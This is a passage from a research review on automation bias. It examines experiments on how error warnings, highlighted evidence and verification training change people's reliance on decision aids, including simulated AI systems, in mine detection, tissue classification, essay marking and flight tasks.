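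| Setting | False alarms, out of 50 images without a mine | Mines missed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm rate | 6 | 11 |
| High false-alarm rate | 12 | 5 |

Half the participants were told the aid's false-alarm rate before each block, and the others had to work it out. Uninformed participants reported mines more readily in the block where the aid did, although mines were equally common in both blocks. Informed participants changed much less between blocks. They also trusted the aid more, but they were no better at detecting mines.

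Reliance was therefore steadier but not more accurate. There was little room for improvement, because participants were 84% accurate in their second block without the aid and 81% to 82% accurate with it. Informed participants should have made a fairly subtle adjustment at the high setting, trusting a rectangle less and the absence of one more. A rectangle at that setting meant a 79% chance of a mine, compared with 87% at the low setting, while no rectangle meant a 12% chance instead of 20%.

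The instructions may have made this harder. They gave the false-alarm rate as 24% or 12% "of the trials", but these were percentages of the images without a mine, so the true rates across all images were half as high. The printed script also seems to tell participants that the high setting might detect fewer mines, when it detected more. This could be a misprint, but if participants heard it, they were misinformed about the aid.

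Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, showed participants the evidence and the advice together on the screen. Participants classified fictitious tissue samples as positive or negative, depending on whether they contained more dark cells or more light ones. A label above each sample showed a simulated AI system's recommendation. The system was wrong on ten of the 60 samples, all of the same kind, in which one colour made up 60% of the cells.

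In the first experiment, 175 students were told that 20% of the system's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 participants, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In the third, one group classified the samples without any advice. The last column of the table gives errors on the mirror-image samples, which had the same proportions with the colours reversed and always came with correct advice.

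| Experiment and information | Errors when the advice was wrong | Errors on mirror-image samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| 1: none | 29% | 5% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 6% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 6% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 5% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 3% |
| 3: warning, but no advice | 4% | 13% |

In the first two experiments, people who knew about the system's errors followed less wrong advice and almost as much right advice, so their reliance was more accurate as well as lower. In the third experiment, which was meant to repeat the second, the warning made almost no difference while the system was giving advice. Combining the second and third experiments gives a reduction of about eight percentage points (95% interval roughly one to 16), so a general warning probably helps a little.

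Vicente and Matute also recommend stating the error rate rather than the success rate. The evidence for this is weak, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly from each other. Only the "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the group with no information, and only in the second half of the samples with wrong advice.

Participants' estimates of the system's error rate again show the gap between stated trust and reliance. The true rate was 16.7%. Students who had received no information estimated it at 22%, closer than either informed group, yet they followed wrong advice most often.

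These experiments suggest that making the evidence visible isn't enough to stop people from following wrong advice. The sample was directly below the advice, and participants had no second task. People without advice misjudged only 4% of the same samples, but people given wrong advice misjudged about a third. Some participants may have accepted the label without studying the sample. Others may have seen a nearly even mixture the way the label described it. Others may have seen the sample correctly but deferred to the system, and only they could have been discounting what they saw. The system was never wrong about samples with a clear majority of one colour, so the experiments don't show whether people would have followed it when it was obviously wrong.

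In the third experiment, after the system was switched off, people who had worked with it and received no warning still got 24% of these samples wrong, while people who had never had advice got 6% wrong. These errors were not discounting, because there was no longer an automated source to defer to. Some participants had apparently learned to read the samples as the system did. But the error rate did fall from 35% to 24%, so part of the earlier effect may have depended on having the label in view.

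Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from these lasting errors, because the warned group got 15% wrong, which was not significantly more than the group without advice. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so the protection is uncertain.

A hiring experiment supports the idea that information about errors can lead people to look for evidence. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to select job applicants using a dashboard with an AI system's recommendations. People who learned that the system could make errors checked the applicants' information more thoroughly. Telling people that they were responsible for the decision did not have this effect, although Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier flight simulations in which responsibility for performance reduced automation bias. People who checked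 more also chose more suitable applicants. Checking may have improved their choices, but more careful people might both check more and choose better.

### Making the aid's verdict more visible

A warning can also increase the influence of an aid. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to mark the same student paper, which came with a report from a fictitious AI-text detector. The report estimated the paper's AI content at either 7% or 87%. For half the teachers at each level, four rather formulaic sentences also appeared in red, described as needing manual review.

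| Report | Average mark out of 100 | Language rating out of 7 | Logical structure rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, no red sentences | 73.3 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| 7%, red sentences | 71.9 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| 87%, no red sentences | 60.6 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 87%, red sentences | 51.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Du and colleagues call the percentage an "algorithmic warning", but it warns about the student, not the detector, so in this report's terms it is the aid's verdict. The red sentences also made evidence more salient, but only evidence that seemed to support that verdict. They lowered the mark by nine points when the detector reported 87%, and made no significant difference when it reported 7%.

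Every teacher could read the whole paper, so the different marks did not come from different evidence. Some teachers may have lowered the mark to penalise the use of AI, but that would be a judgement about fairness rather than quality, and would not explain why they also rated the logical structure of an identical text lower. The ratings of originality, language and structure were very closely related, which suggests that the report gave teachers a bad general impression of the paper and they marked everything down.

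We can't say whether the teachers relied on the detector too much or too little, because the experiment had no correct answer about who wrote the paper. It also had no group without a report, so the 87% may have lowered marks, the 7% may have raised them, or both. The result does show that giving people more evidence can influence their judgment if the aid selects which evidence to highlight. When people are asked to review a paper manually, the highlights can lead them to the sentences that make the aid look right.

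### A prompt to look

In her crew experiment, Skitka had already tried simple versions of the better displays and training that she hoped would reduce commission errors. Forty-eight students did the flight task alone and 96 did it in pairs. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the display while working through 75 multiplication problems.

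A second person could have helped, since people often do a familiar task better when others are present. But people also tend to put in less effort when they share a task. In a study Skitka cites, groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes as people working alone.

In her own experiment, the pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. Across all conditions, participants followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, so they resisted about 46%. If both members of a pair had independently checked that well, and the pair had acted whenever either noticed a problem, pairs would have resisted about 71% and followed fewer than two. The second person evidently did not add an independent check. The multiplication problems may have been partly responsible, but real co-pilots also have other work.

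The training made more difference. Participants who learned about the two kinds of error and had to verify every instruction from the aid followed an average of 2.59 wrong ones, compared with 3.31 for those who only had to verify and 3.84 for those with the usual instructions. Skitka reports a test statistic for the training (F = 12.80) that seems much too large, since her averages and standard deviations imply about 3.8. With 32 individuals or pairs in each group, the training reduced errors by 1.25 compared with the usual instructions (95% interval about 0.4 to 2.1). Compared with the order to verify alone, the reduction was 0.72, but the interval includes zero (about −0.2 to 1.7). The order to verify may also have helped by itself, since the interval for its effect runs from about −0.4 to 1.5.

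The experiment therefore supports combining teaching with an order to verify, but it doesn't establish that the order was useless or that the explanation made the difference. Even the students who learned about the errors followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. Skitka doesn't report how often each group followed the aid's correct instructions, so these students may have recognised more of the wrong ones, or may have become less willing to follow any instruction.

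None of the measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Even if both kinds of error come from failing to check, as Skitka believes, advice about checking is much easier to follow when the aid gives a wrong instruction, because the participant then knows when to check and usually what to look at. To catch an unannounced event, the participant has to keep watching all the gauges and the map without knowing when anything will happen.

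The word "Verify" in the aid's messages may have made no difference because it appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so it didn't show which ones were wrong. It also made checking no easier, since the participant still had to look away from the moving target, find the right gauge and interpret it. And as part of the aid's message, the word drew attention to the aid, which was already the most noticeable source.

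Unlike Skitka's prompt, a visible reading shows the contradiction itself. If the message to press the button for gauge 2 had included that gauge's current reading, participants could have seen from the message that the needle was in the normal range. Skitka did not test such a display, so the failure of her prompt is not evidence against it. People did follow wrong labels placed directly above the tissue samples, which is a reason for caution, but the difference between 60% and 40% dark cells is less obvious than a needle outside the red zone.

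Skitka also suggests designing systems that "encourage, if not demand" that operators consult several sources before deciding. A system could require the operator to enter the gauge reading before the button works. This would take time on every instruction, including the great majority that are right, and operators might start typing the value they expect. But a correct entry would show that the operator had at least read the gauge. If operators typed a normal reading and still obeyed the aid, failure to check could no longer explain the error.
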